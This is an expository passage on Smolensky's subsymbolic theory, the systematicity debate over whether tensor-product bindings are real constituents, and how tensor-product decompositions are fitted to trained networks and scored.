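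The example shows that soft constraints can produce behaviour that looks like rule-following. It is weaker evidence about networks that learn, because Riley and Smolensky built the knowledge in by using the laws of physics to decide which combinations got an atom. It is therefore not very surprising that the network follows those laws under ideal conditions.

A network for reasoning about rooms depended less on its designers' choices. Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton asked people to describe imagined rooms using 40 features, such as whether the room has a window or contains a toilet, and computed the connections from the statistics of the answers. Given a room with a ceiling and an oven, the network infers a coffee cup and a coffee pot but no fireplace or computer. Many AI programs of the time would have made these inferences with a schema, a stored package of facts about typical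 kitchens. This network has no unit or data structure for any type of room. In it, a typical bathroom is a combination of features with higher harmony than similar combinations, such as a bathroom without a bathtub. Smolensky says that schemata are useful for describing such a network, but too imprecise to be the basis of a formal model of it.

### Eliminate, implement or approximate

There are three main views about what place symbols should have in a theory of such networks.

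**Eliminativism** holds that symbols should have no role in explaining cognition. The usual example is Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network. Young children often say "went" correctly, later switch to "goed", and eventually return to "went". The traditional explanation is that they learn the rule "add -ed" and for a while apply it too widely. The network provides an explanation without a rule. It stores every verb in the same connections, which produce "went" reliably while the vocabulary is small and mostly irregular. As regular verbs accumulate, they shift the connections so far towards "-ed" that the network produces "goed" until further training corrects it.

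Smolensky says that networks only approximate symbols, but he doesn't think they should replace symbolic theories in general. He points out that successful lower-level theories usually enrich the higher-level ones and explain where they fail. He also says that it is easy to read into the connectionist literature the claim that rules have no role, which suggests some caution about attributing that claim to Rumelhart and McClelland, his co-authors on the rooms network. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) is about whether networks threaten the everyday psychology of beliefs and desires, which is a separate issue from eliminativism about symbols.

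**Implementationalism** holds that the symbolic account is exact and complete, and that the network is merely the hardware on which the symbolic system runs. Its best-known defence is Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988), whose argument depends on whether mental representations have constituents, the subject of the next section. Marcus's *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) starts from how easily people extend general relationships to unfamiliar cases. Someone who hears "if glork then frum", and then "glork", can infer "frum" without knowing what either word means. Similarly, any name that can be the subject of a sentence can also be its object. Marcus questions whether a network without symbols and variables can explain this ability. An implementationalist would say that a network that generalizes in this way has implemented symbols, whether or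 not its designers intended it to.

Smolensky's position, **limitivism**, holds that symbolic rules correctly describe what a network approaches under ideal conditions, while the subsymbolic equations describe what it does in all conditions. Implementationalists treat a departure from the rules as a hardware fault that reveals little about the computation. Limitivists expect departures to follow a pattern that the subsymbolic theory can explain, as they do in the circuit network. Eliminativists would expect such patterns too, but limitivists hold that the rules are also needed to explain which states the network approaches.

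### Which limit?

Smolensky's 1988 article contains the idea of limitivism, though not the word. He borrows the linguists' distinction between competence (what a system would do under ideal conditions) and performance (what it actually does). He describes unlimited time as "the limit in which the performance theory is governed by the competence theory".

Time is only one of the quantities that could be taken to a limit, and the case for each is different.

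- **Time and noise** go together in the circuit network, since the network has to cool slowly for the randomness to disappear without leaving it stuck in a wrong answer. For this limit there is a proof.
- **Size** matters for tensor products with random role vectors, since more dimensions mean less crosstalk between a given number of bindings. This concerns what a vector can hold, and doesn't guarantee that a network will use it properly.
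- **Training** should bring a network closer to the regularities in its data. Smolensky treats increasingly accurate prediction from more and more examples as a goal for networks, and he doesn't prove that a network will end up with symbolic rules.
- **Precision** works in the opposite direction. Smolensky regards networks as continuous systems, and their computer simulations, which advance in small discrete steps, as approximations to them. Finer steps bring a simulation closer to the continuous system, which is not the same as bringing it closer to symbols.

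Richard Golden, one of the commentators, in effect proposed another limit, certainty. Logic deals with propositions that are true or false, while probability theory also allows degrees of belief in between. Probability theory agrees with logic when every belief is certain. Golden therefore suggested defining Smolensky's networks as systems for statistical inference, of which logical inference is a special case.

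Some departures from the rules would remain even in the limit. If the circuit network receives contradictory information, it cannot satisfy every law, however long it runs. The proof about time also does not apply to a transformer, which sends each token through a fixed number of layers and has no slow cooling. Anyone claiming that a transformer approaches a symbol system in a limit has to specify what is being increased and show that the departures shrink as it grows.

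### Exact vectors and inexact processing

"Approximate" can describe a network's processing of its representations or the representations themselves. The 1988 article is mainly about processing, while the fitting studies since 2019 are about representations. Neither kind of approximation affects the mathematics of the tensor product.

Even a network whose vectors are perfect tensor products can process them in a way that is only approximately symbolic. Suppose two bindings contribute 3 and 4 to the input of a unit. If the unit is linear, its output is 7, and removing the first binding always lowers it by 3. But if the output cannot exceed 5, the unit produces 5 with both bindings and 4 with the second alone, so removing the first lowers it by only 1. The effect of a binding now depends on what else is in the structure, even though the vector is an exact sum. Smolensky notes that in a purely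 linear network, the laws relating whole patterns have the same form as those relating units. In most interesting networks, which are nonlinear, this holds only approximately.

Conversely, a network's behaviour can follow symbolic rules exactly even if its vectors only approximate the symbolic form. The list-reversing networks that McCoy and colleagues trained got every test list right. That would be possible even if their vectors differed somewhat from the best-fitting tensor products, as long as the decoder tolerated the difference.

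### What the commentators objected to

Louise Antony and Joseph Levine asked what it could mean for a symbolic theory to be approximately true. According to such a theory, the mind contains structured representations and operations that respond to their structure. If the network has neither, they argued, the theory is approximately true only of the inputs and outputs, and its explanation of them is "fantasy". But if the structure helps explain what the network does, the network implements the symbolic theory after all.

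The symbolic description of the circuit network captures more than its inputs and outputs, because it also gets the order of the intermediate steps roughly right. Yet the network violates the rules in ways that an exact implementation would not. The example suggests that a network can fall between implementing symbolic rules exactly and matching only their inputs and outputs, but it does not show that trained networks do.

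Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields questioned whether the difficulty of giving an exact conceptual account of a network shows that one is impossible in principle. They argued that if we know the network's equations and which patterns stand for which concepts, we can calculate its behaviour at the conceptual level as precisely as we like, given enough computing time. This seems right, and it is compatible with Smolensky's hypothesis that exact conceptual accounts are generally intractable, which is weaker than saying that they don't exist. But a long calculation from the activations of thousands of units is far from the compact set of rules that symbolic theorists were looking for.

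The comparison with physics also drew criticism. Carol Cleland pointed out that a more fundamental level does not always give the better explanation. She borrowed an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a cubical peg slightly less than an inch wide passes through a one-inch square hole but not through a round hole one inch across. The explanation is that the peg and board are rigid and the peg fits only the square hole. Tracking every particle would not improve this explanation. By the same reasoning, a symbolic rule could be the right explanation of an inference even if the inference consists entirely of unit activity.

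William Bechtel thought that Smolensky's claim might apply only to the symbolic theories of the time. When scientists study a system at two levels, what they learn at one usually leads them to revise their account of the other. Work on networks might, for instance, lead them to treat concepts as temporary patterns that change with learning rather than as fixed items in memory. A revised conceptual theory might then fit much better than the existing ones.

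Robert Lindsay argued that Smolensky had also made symbolic models look more rigid than they are, since they too can weigh many soft constraints, even if few did so at the time. Smolensky had acknowledged that programmers can soften symbolic systems by adding machinery, and claimed only that networks are soft without it. So a system's graceful failure isn't enough to show that it is subsymbolic.

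In the article, Smolensky also anticipates the objection that networks and ordinary computers cannot differ in any way that matters, because each can simulate the other. He accepts that they can simulate each other. But when a computer simulates a network, its symbols stand for activations and connection strengths, not for the concepts in which people think. He disputes that a complete account can be given in terms of those concepts.

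John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, was more sympathetic. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), a draft of his commentary, he called a level between symbols and neurons plausible enough to be worth exploring. He was even more interested in the conjecture that the symbolic level is not self-sufficient. But in *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988), he complained that Smolensky's answer to the commentaries did not deal with words that have special pronunciations. He found the example of "high-sticked" even more telling. In ice hockey, a player who hits an opponent with a raised stick has "high-sticked" him. The past tense of "stick" is "stuck", but this verb comes from a noun and takes the regular ending. A network that works only from the sound of a verb cannot make this distinction, but a rule that refers to the verb's origin can. McCarthy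 also thought that connectionists had dealt with only one kind of brittleness, the kind that partial conclusions can relieve.

### Explaining what networks learn

To test any of this, researchers have to know which patterns in a network stand for which concepts. In 1988, Smolensky described three ways to find out. One was to borrow features from existing theories, as Rumelhart and McClelland had done with the sounds of verbs. Another was to work backwards from human behaviour, for example by turning people's similarity judgements into vectors. The third was to train a network and analyse the representations it developed. He reported that these efforts had so far met with "at best modest success" and expected any substantial test of the connectionist approach to be at least a decade away.

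Smolensky argued in 1990 that someone would still have to explain whatever a network learned. His argument applies to the third of these methods. Language models have since learned to represent language without help from theorists, and McCoy and colleagues still describe the mechanisms inside neural networks as poorly understood.

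## Are the parts of a tensor product real constituents?

When a network holds a tensor product representation of "cats chase dogs", its units carry a single set of numbers, the sum of three bindings. The printed sentence plainly contains the word "cats", but it is less clear whether the sum contains the binding of "cats" to the subject role in the same sense. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made this kind of containment the test of whether networks could be models of the mind, and Smolensky says his work on tensor products began as a response to them.

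### The argument from systematicity

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property of thought systematicity: the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think certain related things. They introduce it through language. A tourist who memorizes a phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like that in their grammar. (Vocabulary is different, since a person can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".)

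The traditional explanation is that sentences have parts. Suppose "John" and "Mary" are both noun phrases, and a noun phrase followed by "loves" and another noun phrase makes a sentence. Someone who knows this can form "John loves Mary", "Mary loves John", "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary". If each sentence were a single symbol without parts, understanding one would not imply understanding another, just as knowing the word "rabbit" does not imply knowing the word "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to thoughts, and conclude that the mental representations of the thoughts that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John must consist of the same parts in a different arrangement.

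An older argument for the same conclusion starts from productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could reject that argument, because people have this ability only in an idealized sense that ignores the limits of memory. Systematicity, by contrast, concerns abilities that people actually have, and perhaps animals too. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubt that anyone will find an animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but not one of a triangle larger than a square. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, argues that even honeybee navigation is systematic.

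### What Fodor and Pylyshyn count as a constituent

Fodor and Pylyshyn defend what they call the classical view, on which the mind operates on structured symbols as a conventional computer does. On this view, some mental representations have parts that are themselves representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. The view also holds that mental processes respond to this arrangement. For example, an operation that turns any representation of the form "P and Q" into P works the same way however complicated P and Q are.

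They mean "parts" literally. When a classical machine writes "A and B" on its tape, the symbol "A" is physically there. A simple network could also infer "A" from "A and B", using one node labelled "A and B" connected to another labelled "A". Activity in the first node would cause activity in the second, but no part of the first node means A. The "A" appears only in its label, and swapping the labels would not change how the network behaves.

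Replacing the node with a pattern over many units doesn't change this, they argue, because the individual units may not represent anything. Even if the units stand for features, the features needn't be constituents. A network might represent "cup" by features such as "has a handle". But "has a handle" follows from the definition of a cup and isn't part of the symbol "cup", whereas "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

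They also consider giving each role-filler pair its own feature, so that the thought that John loves Mary becomes the set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. They find two faults with this proposal:

- **It confuses thoughts.** "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would separate them, but the mind would then need about as many features as there are sentences.
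- **It leaves systematicity unexplained.** If John-subject and John-object are features without parts, they are no more related to each other than to "has a handle". Nothing explains why a mind that has one should also have the other.

Connectionists therefore face a dilemma, restated in *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009). If they can't explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate. If they explain it by building a classical symbol system out of units and connections, they have shown how a brain might implement the classical theory but haven't offered an alternative to it. Fodor and Pylyshyn have no objection to networks as implementations. One way out would be a network that has structured representations but works by association. They call this "Utopian", saying that nobody had made a serious proposal for putting constituents into a network. *Autonomy, implementation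 and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) objects that connectionists had made many attempts to do this, so structured representation couldn't be the main point of disagreement.

### Coffee with and without a cup

Smolensky's first reply dates from 1987, before Fodor and Pylyshyn's article was in print. He imagined a network that represents a cup with coffee by the presence or absence of many small features, and asked what remains after subtracting the representation of a cup without coffee. With a few of the features, the calculation looks like this:

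| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Finger-sized handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The difference is a vector for coffee only as it occurs in a cup. The same subtraction with a can of coffee would leave features of dry granules, with none of hot liquid or porcelain. So the network has a family of similar coffee vectors, none of which represents coffee in general. Smolensky considered these vectors constituents in an approximate sense, which fits his view that symbolic descriptions of networks are approximations.

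The example shows that a distributed pattern can have meaningful parts, but it doesn't explain systematicity, because that explanation requires the same part to recur in different thoughts. The example also depends on a feature, "brown liquid touching porcelain", that already describes how the coffee and the cup are arranged.

Tensor products have constituents in a stricter sense, because a given binding adds the same numbers to the vector in every context. Subtracting "Mary loves Bill" from "John loves Bill" therefore gives the same result as subtracting "Mary loves Sally" from "John loves Sally". Tensor products also avoid both faults of the role-filler features. Nested roles distinguish two clauses, because each clause fills its own role in the larger sentence. John-subject and John-object are now related, since both are products of the same vector for John.

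The linearly transformed version keeps this last advantage only if it uses few dimensions. With enough dimensions, W can reintroduce the unrelated features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized, so only a low-dimensional fit would count against their argument.

### Fodor and McLaughlin's objections

In 1990, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied that the constituents of a tensor product exist only in the mathematics. Philosophers call an actual occurrence of a representation a token of it, and say that the representation is "tokened" when it occurs. (This has nothing to do with the tokens of a language model.) In these terms, their objections are:

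1. Whenever a classical representation is tokened, so are its constituents. Nobody can write "John loves Mary" without writing "John".
2. When a network's units hold a sum of bindings, the separate bindings are not tokened.
3. Something that is not tokened cannot cause anything. The bindings therefore can't cause the network's behaviour, as classical constituents do.
4. An architecture that merely permits systematicity doesn't explain it. Minds are systematic as a matter of psychological law, but a designer can build a network that is systematic or one that isn't.

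The second claim is easy to check with the letter vectors used earlier. The binding for A in first position is [1, 0; 2, 0], and the binding for B in second position is [3, 3; 1, 1]. When the network represents the list AB, its four units have the activations [4, 3; 3, 1], which match neither binding.

### Storing parts without containing them

The philosopher Tim van Gelder accepted that classical constituents always occur along with the whole, but held that a representation can have compositional structure without them. *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (van Gelder, 1989) distinguishes two kinds of compositionality. In **concatenative** compositionality, a token of the whole contains tokens of the parts, as a written sentence contains its words. **Functional** compositionality requires only general and reliable processes for building the whole from its parts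 and recovering them.

His example comes from logic. Kurt Gödel devised a way to encode each formula as a single number. Suppose the code for "not" is 3 and the code for P is 5. Then the code for "not P" is

2<sup>3</sup> × 3<sup>5</sup> = 8 × 243 = 1944.

Factorizing 1944 as 2³ × 3⁵ recovers the 3 and the 5 in the right order, but the written numeral 1944 does not contain a 5. Van Gelder counts tensor products as functionally compositional too, because multiplication and addition build the representation and unbinding recovers the fillers. He says that a representation of structure need not itself be structured.

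A classical theorist might accept this but argue that functional compositionality is good enough for the hardware, as long as the level above it is classical. Van Gelder replies that this concedes too much, because classical theorists explain behaviour by the physical presence of symbols. Without it, they need another explanation of how the processing works.

The Gödel example has a weakness, though. A machine that factorized 1944, wrote down 3 and 5, and then applied rules to them would simply be a classical machine with compressed storage. Tensor products make a better case because a network can use the structure without unpacking it first. Tetzlaff, who defends the classical view, works through Smolensky's mathematics for a network that exchanges the two branches of a tree in one step. The equivalent for lists of two letters is a single matrix multiplication:

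[4, 3; 3, 1] × [1, 1; 0, −1] = [4, 1; 3, 2].

This matrix reverses any two-letter list, turning AB into BA, for example. It is the sum of two simpler matrices: [0, 0; 1, 0], which moves the second letter to first place, and [1, 1; −1, −1], which moves the first letter to second place. A conventional program would make these moves in separate steps and store a letter in between. In the network, design or training has combined them into one set of connections, so the network never extracts a letter and holds it separately.

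### Can a binding cause anything?

The reversing network responds correctly to both letters without separating them. To see whether this makes the bindings causes, we can look at a simpler network that recovers only the first letter. Its connections multiply the activations by the unbinding vector [1, −1], which subtracts the second column from the first.

| List | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
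| AB | [4, 3; 3, 1] | [1, 2], the vector for A |
| AA | [2, 1; 4, 2] | [1, 2], the vector for A |
| BB | [6, 3; 2, 1] | [3, 1], the vector for B |

Changing the second letter changes all four activations but not the output, while changing the first letter does change the output. By the usual experimental standard of varying one thing and holding the others fixed, the first binding affects the output and the second does not.

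Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that only the four activations caused anything, and that "A in first position" is just our description of part of them. This answer has some force because the activations don't determine the description. The matrix [4, 3; 3, 1] is also the sum of [4, 0; 3, 0] and [0, 3; 0, 1]. In a network with two registers and role vectors [1, 0] and [0, 1], that sum would represent another letter, C, with the vector [4, 3], followed by B. As Tetzlaff notes, a vector is the sum of infinitely many different pairs of vectors, and most of these pairs have no meaning. Smolensky picks out the right pairs with a procedure that translates symbol trees into vectors and back. But the procedure is part of his theory and the network never carries it out, so it seems no better than the labels on Fodor and Pylyshyn's nodes.

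The network's connections can determine how the activations divide into bindings when the activations alone do not. Suppose the next stage recovers the first letter with [1, −1] and the second with [0, 1]. The role vector for each position must have an inner product of 1 with its own unbinding vector and 0 with the other. Only [1, 0] and [1, 1] meet these conditions, so this network treats the activations as AB and not as CB. One unbinding vector wouldn't be enough, since [1, −1] gives the same output for A bound to [1, 0] and A bound to [2, 1]. In general, the number of linearly independent unbinding vectors must equal the number of role dimensions. The division into bindings is then a fact about how the network works and not just about how we describe it. The division is less clear in large trained networks, because they have nonlinear units and different parts of the network might divide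 the same vector differently.

Smolensky suggested in 1995 that the bindings in a tensor product representation are like the notes of a chord. The sound waves of the notes add up to one complex wave, yet each note has its own effects, and a listener can pick it out. Tetzlaff thinks the analogy fails because the separate waves of a chord are physically present and pass through one another unchanged, whereas the vectors in a sum need never have existed. But when a single loudspeaker plays a recorded chord, its cone makes one complicated movement, which we can divide into pure tones or in countless other ways. The ear picks out the tones because different places in the inner ear resonate at different frequencies. The notes therefore seem to have much the same status as the bindings, since in both cases the receiver responds to one component and ignores the rest. If a note from this loudspeaker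 can make a tuning fork ring, it is hard to see why a binding can't make an output unit respond.

Tetzlaff answers two other attempts to give the bindings a causal role more convincingly:

- **The bindings as earlier causes.** Several connectionists pointed out that a network could produce each binding separately before adding them up, so that the bindings would be among the causes of whatever the sum does later. Tetzlaff replies that a network would treat the same sum in the same way if it had arisen by accident, so the history adds nothing to the explanation.
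- **Distance between vectors.** Van Gelder argued in 1990 that representations with similar constituents lie close together, and that networks respond to a vector's location. Tetzlaff cites a study by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues of recurrent networks that learned to predict strings from a simple grammar. Similar strings had similar vectors in the small networks, but the correspondence weakened as the number of units grew.

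### The rejoinder from implementation

Suppose the bindings are present and affect behaviour. McLaughlin holds that a connectionist who explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought has not offered an alternative to it. Tetzlaff shows how this charge would apply to tensor products. He argues that if the bindings occur whenever the sum does, tensor products satisfy the classical definition, and he writes out a short grammar for them. The same reasoning applies to the connections. The matrix that reverses lists is a sum of two matrices, one for each step of the conventional program, so if the parts of a sum are really present, the steps are present too. The network would then be a classical machine that carries out many steps at once.

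So Smolensky can't simply insist that the bindings are as real as classical constituents. He needs a difference between his networks and implementations of classical systems that holds even if the bindings are present, and he finds it in the processing. He grants that a network could carry out symbolic rules one after another. Such a network might be faster than a conventional program and tolerate more hardware faults, he says, but it would be just as brittle. He would rather have networks process sentences through soft constraints, as his circuit network processes questions. Their representations would then have symbolic structure, but they would follow symbolic rules only approximately.

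This position is coherent, but the list-reversing network is not an example of it. That network follows a symbolic rule exactly, and differs from a conventional program only in having no intermediate stage. It implements the program if an implementation only has to give the same output for every input and use the same structure to do so, but not if an implementation has to reproduce the program's steps in order.

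Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, says that the central claim of attempts like Smolensky's is that networks can have combinatorial syntax and processes sensitive to it. Fodor and Pylyshyn define classical models by these two properties, so Smolensky's networks count as classical unless a classical model must also have literal parts.

### Does either architecture explain systematicity?

The remaining objection is that networks merely permit systematicity. In Tetzlaff's account of Smolensky's explanation, a network that can represent "John loves Mary" already has everything it needs to represent "Mary loves John": the vectors for John, loves and Mary, the role vectors, and the operations that combine them. The connections that recover Mary from the object role will also recover John from it, because the unbinding vector doesn't depend on the filler. Given tensor products and linear unbinding,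 the ability to store and recover one thought guarantees the ability to store and recover the other.

Fodor and McLaughlin are right that nothing about neural networks in general guarantees tensor products. A network can also give every sentence its own unit, and then it can represent some sentences without being able to represent closely related ones. But symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A classical system could have one category of noun phrases for subjects and another for objects, with "John" only in the first. It would have structured symbols and rules that respond to structure, but it couldn't represent the thought that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never go through a stage in which noun phrases have a different internal structure as subjects and as objects, but this is an empirical finding that doesn't follow from children having symbols.

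Each side therefore needs an additional assumption. Classical theorists must assume that the same symbols can appear in every position, and Smolensky must assume that the network uses the same filler vectors in every role. I see no reason to treat the first assumption as part of the architecture and the second as an accident.

In a trained network, the assumption might hold because of training. A network with limited space that has to handle thousands of words in many roles would benefit from reusing its vectors. That benefit could plausibly lead a designer to reuse them, but it doesn't show that training finds the same solution. By 1994, six years after the challenge, researchers had proposed quite a number of models as answers to it. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) describes it as generally unclear whether they succeeded.

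### What trained networks could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts that researchers can check. To test whether a network is systematic, they can train it on sentences in which "John" is never an object and see whether it handles "Mary loves John". This test requires no assumptions about the network's vectors. Researchers can also compare vectors to see whether a binding contributes the same numbers in every sentence, as in a tensor product, or varies with its surroundings, as the representation of coffee does, and whether John-subject and John-object have anything in common. To learn whether later stages of the network respond to the bindings, they can replace one binding with another and observe the output.

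Such results could refute the claim that networks have only unstructured representations. They could also refute Smolensky, if each word's contribution turned out to depend on all the others. But they would not show how human minds work, since a systematic network shows only that one kind of mechanism is sufficient, or establish that human thought is systematic, which some critics deny. *Systematicity redux* (2009) defends that premise and sets aside attempts to answer the challenge.

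Other disagreements would remain even if researchers knew all of a network's activations and connections. They could agree that the next stage responds to one binding and ignores the others, but still disagree about whether that binding is "tokened". They could agree on every step of the computation, but not on whether it implements a classical program. And they could agree that training produced systematic behaviour, but disagree about whether an explanation of it can appeal to training or must rely on the architecture alone.

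## How is a tensor product fitted to a trained network?

Researchers can test whether a network's vectors consist of bindings by trying to build the same vectors from bindings and measuring how close they get. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) introduced this method in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* and called the fitted model a Tensor Product Decomposition Network. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues extended the method to more types of network, including large language models, under the name DISCOVER. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, call nearly the same model a Tensor Product Encoder. All three fit a linearly transformed TPR to the vectors of a trained network, although the 2018 formula has no constant b.

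### The procedure

For the list-reversing network, the procedure has six steps:

1. Train the network, then keep its weights fixed.
2. Run the encoder on many lists and record the vector E that it produces for each. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues used 50,000 lists of one to six letters, and the vectors had 64 entries.
3. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule that gives every letter in every list a role.
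4. Choose the size of the filler and role vectors. With 20 entries each, their tensor product has 400 entries, and W turns these into 64.
5. Find the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that bring the formula's vectors as close as possible to the recorded ones.
6. Give the formula's vectors for new lists to the network's own decoder, and check whether it still produces the right output.

In the fifth step, closeness means a small mean squared error:

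(1/N) Σ |E<sub>s</sub> − Ê<sub>s</sub>|².

Here E<sub>s</sub> is the network's vector for list s, Ê<sub>s</sub> is the formula's vector for the same list, and N is the number of lists. The researchers start with random values for the filler vectors, role vectors and W, then repeatedly change them slightly in the direction that reduces the error, as in ordinary network training. They use another 2,000 lists to decide when to stop. They can't find the best values by solving linear equations because the unknowns multiply one another.

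The fitting does not use the decoder, so the sixth step is a separate check. The researchers also do no further training after replacing the encoder with the formula. Otherwise the decoder might learn to use the formula's vectors even if they were quite unlike the encoder's.

Many settings of the formula give exactly the same vectors. For example, doubling every filler vector and halving W does not change the result. The fitted vector for the letter Q therefore means little by itself, and only the whole formula can be compared with the network.

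Other networks require adjustments. When McCoy and colleagues first applied the method to networks that encode English sentences, learning a filler vector for every word from scratch worked poorly, so they used each network's existing word vectors and learned only a linear transformation of them. In large language models, a few entries of the vectors can have much larger values than the rest without mattering much to the model's behaviour, and these entries would dominate the squared error. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues therefore rescaled every entry to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before fitting, and reversed the rescaling before putting a fitted vector back into a language model.

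### Six role schemes

The fillers of a list are simply its letters, but the roles are a hypothesis about the network. The 2018 paper tries six role schemes, shown here for the list Q, M, Z, C:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | first of four | second of four | third of four | fourth of four |
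| Wickelroles | between the start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and the end |
| Tree position | left | right, left, left | right, left, right | right, right |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

A bidirectional role combines a letter's position from the left with its position from the right, which is equivalent to giving its position and the list's length. There is some evidence that people remember the letters of a written word this way. Wickelroles, named after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, are the neighbourhood roles that Rumelhart and McClelland used to model the past tense.

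An item's tree position depends on how the list is divided into groups. The table uses the grouping [Q [[M Z] C]], so the path from the top of the tree to M goes right, left, left. In the 2018 experiments, which used digits instead of letters, an algorithm grouped the digits according to their values. It gave this shape to the list 3, 1, 1, 6.

The bag of words gives every letter the same role, so it records how often each letter occurs but not the order of the letters. It serves as the null hypothesis that the network's vectors have no structure.

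The schemes make different predictions about which lists have something in common. Consider what happens to the vector when C disappears from the end of QMZC:

- With left-to-right roles, the bindings of Q, M and Z stay the same.
- With right-to-left roles, all three change, since Z is now last, M second from last and Q third from last.
- With bidirectional roles, all three change too, because the list is shorter.
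- With Wickelroles, only the binding of Z changes, because Z has lost its right-hand neighbour.

The number of roles also varies widely. For lists of up to six letters, the left-to-right and right-to-left schemes have 6 roles each. The bidirectional scheme has 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21, one for each combination of list length and position. There are 27 × 27 = 729 Wickelroles, since each neighbour can be any of 26 letters or the edge of the list. For sentences, the number of Wickelroles grows with the square of the vocabulary, so McCoy and colleagues left them out of their sentence experiments.

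### Two measures of fit

The mean squared error is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the network's vectors. One remedy, which the 2018 paper uses to compare sentence encoders, is to divide it by the error of a fit to random vectors. A more common measure is R², the share of the variation in the vectors that the formula reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ |E<sub>s</sub> − Ê<sub>s</sub>|² / Σ |E<sub>s</sub> − Ē|².

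Ē is the average of the network's vectors. R² is 1 if the formula reproduces every vector exactly and 0 if it does no better than always giving the average. The difference E<sub>s</sub> − Ê<sub>s</sub> is the misfit, the part of the network's vector that the formula leaves out.

**Substitution accuracy** measures behaviour instead. It is the proportion of new inputs for which the decoder produces the whole output correctly from the formula's vector. This is a strict standard. A decoder that got each letter right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get only about 94% of six-letter lists completely right. The 2026 DISCOVER paper calls the same measure approximation accuracy.

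Either measure can be good while the other is poor. Suppose a network's vectors have two entries. The first is 10 or −10 and has no effect on the decoder's output. The second is 1 or −1 and determines which of two outputs the decoder produces. If the values in each entry are equally common and the two entries are unrelated, the total variance of the vectors is 10² + 1² = 101.

| What the formula reproduces | R² | Substitution accuracy |
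|---|---|---|
| Only the first entry | 1 − 1/101 ≈ 0.99 | chance |
| Only the second entry | 1 − 100/101 ≈ 0.01 | 100% |

In practice, substitution accuracy is often higher than R². Zhang and McCoy fitted tensor products to recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists, and report an average substitution accuracy of 99.97% and an average R² of 0.9385. The fit therefore missed about 6% of the variation, which the decoders hardly needed. That variation could still carry information that a different task, or a different part of a larger network, would depend on.

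Substitution accuracy has to be compared with the network's own accuracy, since even a perfect copy of the vectors would repeat the network's mistakes. Measuring it also requires a decoder, which some networks lack. For sentence encoders without one, McCoy and colleagues trained a classifier on the original vectors, for instance to label film reviews as favourable or not, and measured how often it gave the same label when given the formula's vectors. For some of the language-model experiments, they trained a new decoder to reconstruct a sentence from one of the model's vectors. A high score in that test shows that the formula captures what the new decoder uses, but the language model itself might use something else.

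### Why a fit can fail

The formula has many adjustable numbers, but it cannot fit every network. Once the roles are fixed, it requires exact relationships between the vectors of different lists, and a network's vectors need not satisfy them.

Suppose the roles are left-to-right, and write Q<sub>1</sub> for what Q in first position contributes to the vector, M<sub>2</sub> for what M in second position contributes, and so on. Then

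TPR(QMZ) − TPR(QS) + TPR(VS)

= (Q<sub>1</sub> + M<sub>2</sub> + Z<sub>3</sub> + b) − (Q<sub>1</sub> + S<sub>2</sub> + b) + (V<sub>1</sub> + S<sub>2</sub> + b)

= V<sub>1</sub> + M<sub>2</sub> + Z<sub>3</sub> + b

= TPR(VMZ).

Subtracting the vector for QS from the vector for any sequence that starts with Q, then adding the vector for VS, gives the vector for the same sequence with V in first position. Any three of these four vectors determine the fourth.

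An encoder would break this rule if, for example, one entry of its vector were 1 when the list starts with V and ends with Z, and 0 otherwise. That entry is 0 for QMZ, QS and VS, so the equation predicts 0 for VMZ, but the encoder gives 1. No choice of filler vectors, role vectors, W and b can reproduce this entry, because it depends on two letters jointly and the formula only adds up separate contributions.

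Bidirectional roles impose fewer relationships. Q is first of three in QMZ but first of two in QS, so its contributions no longer cancel. The equation has to hold only for lists of the same length:

TPR(QMZ) − TPR(QST) + TPR(VST) = TPR(VMZ).

This is still a strong condition. A network could give each of the roughly 321 million lists of one to six letters an unrelated vector. With bidirectional roles, the formula has to produce all of these vectors from the contributions of 26 × 21 = 546 bindings and the constant b.

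Relationships like these also allow a test without any fitting. McCoy and colleagues used sentences such as

"I see now" − "I see" = "you know now" − "you know".

With left-to-right roles, both sides reduce to the contribution of "now" in third position. With right-to-left roles, adding "now" moves the other words one place further from the end, so the equation fails. The equation also holds for a bag of words, so a single equation can't identify the role scheme. The researchers therefore wrote sets of equations that hold under different schemes and measured the distance between the two sides using each network's vectors.

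### Two claims in one formula

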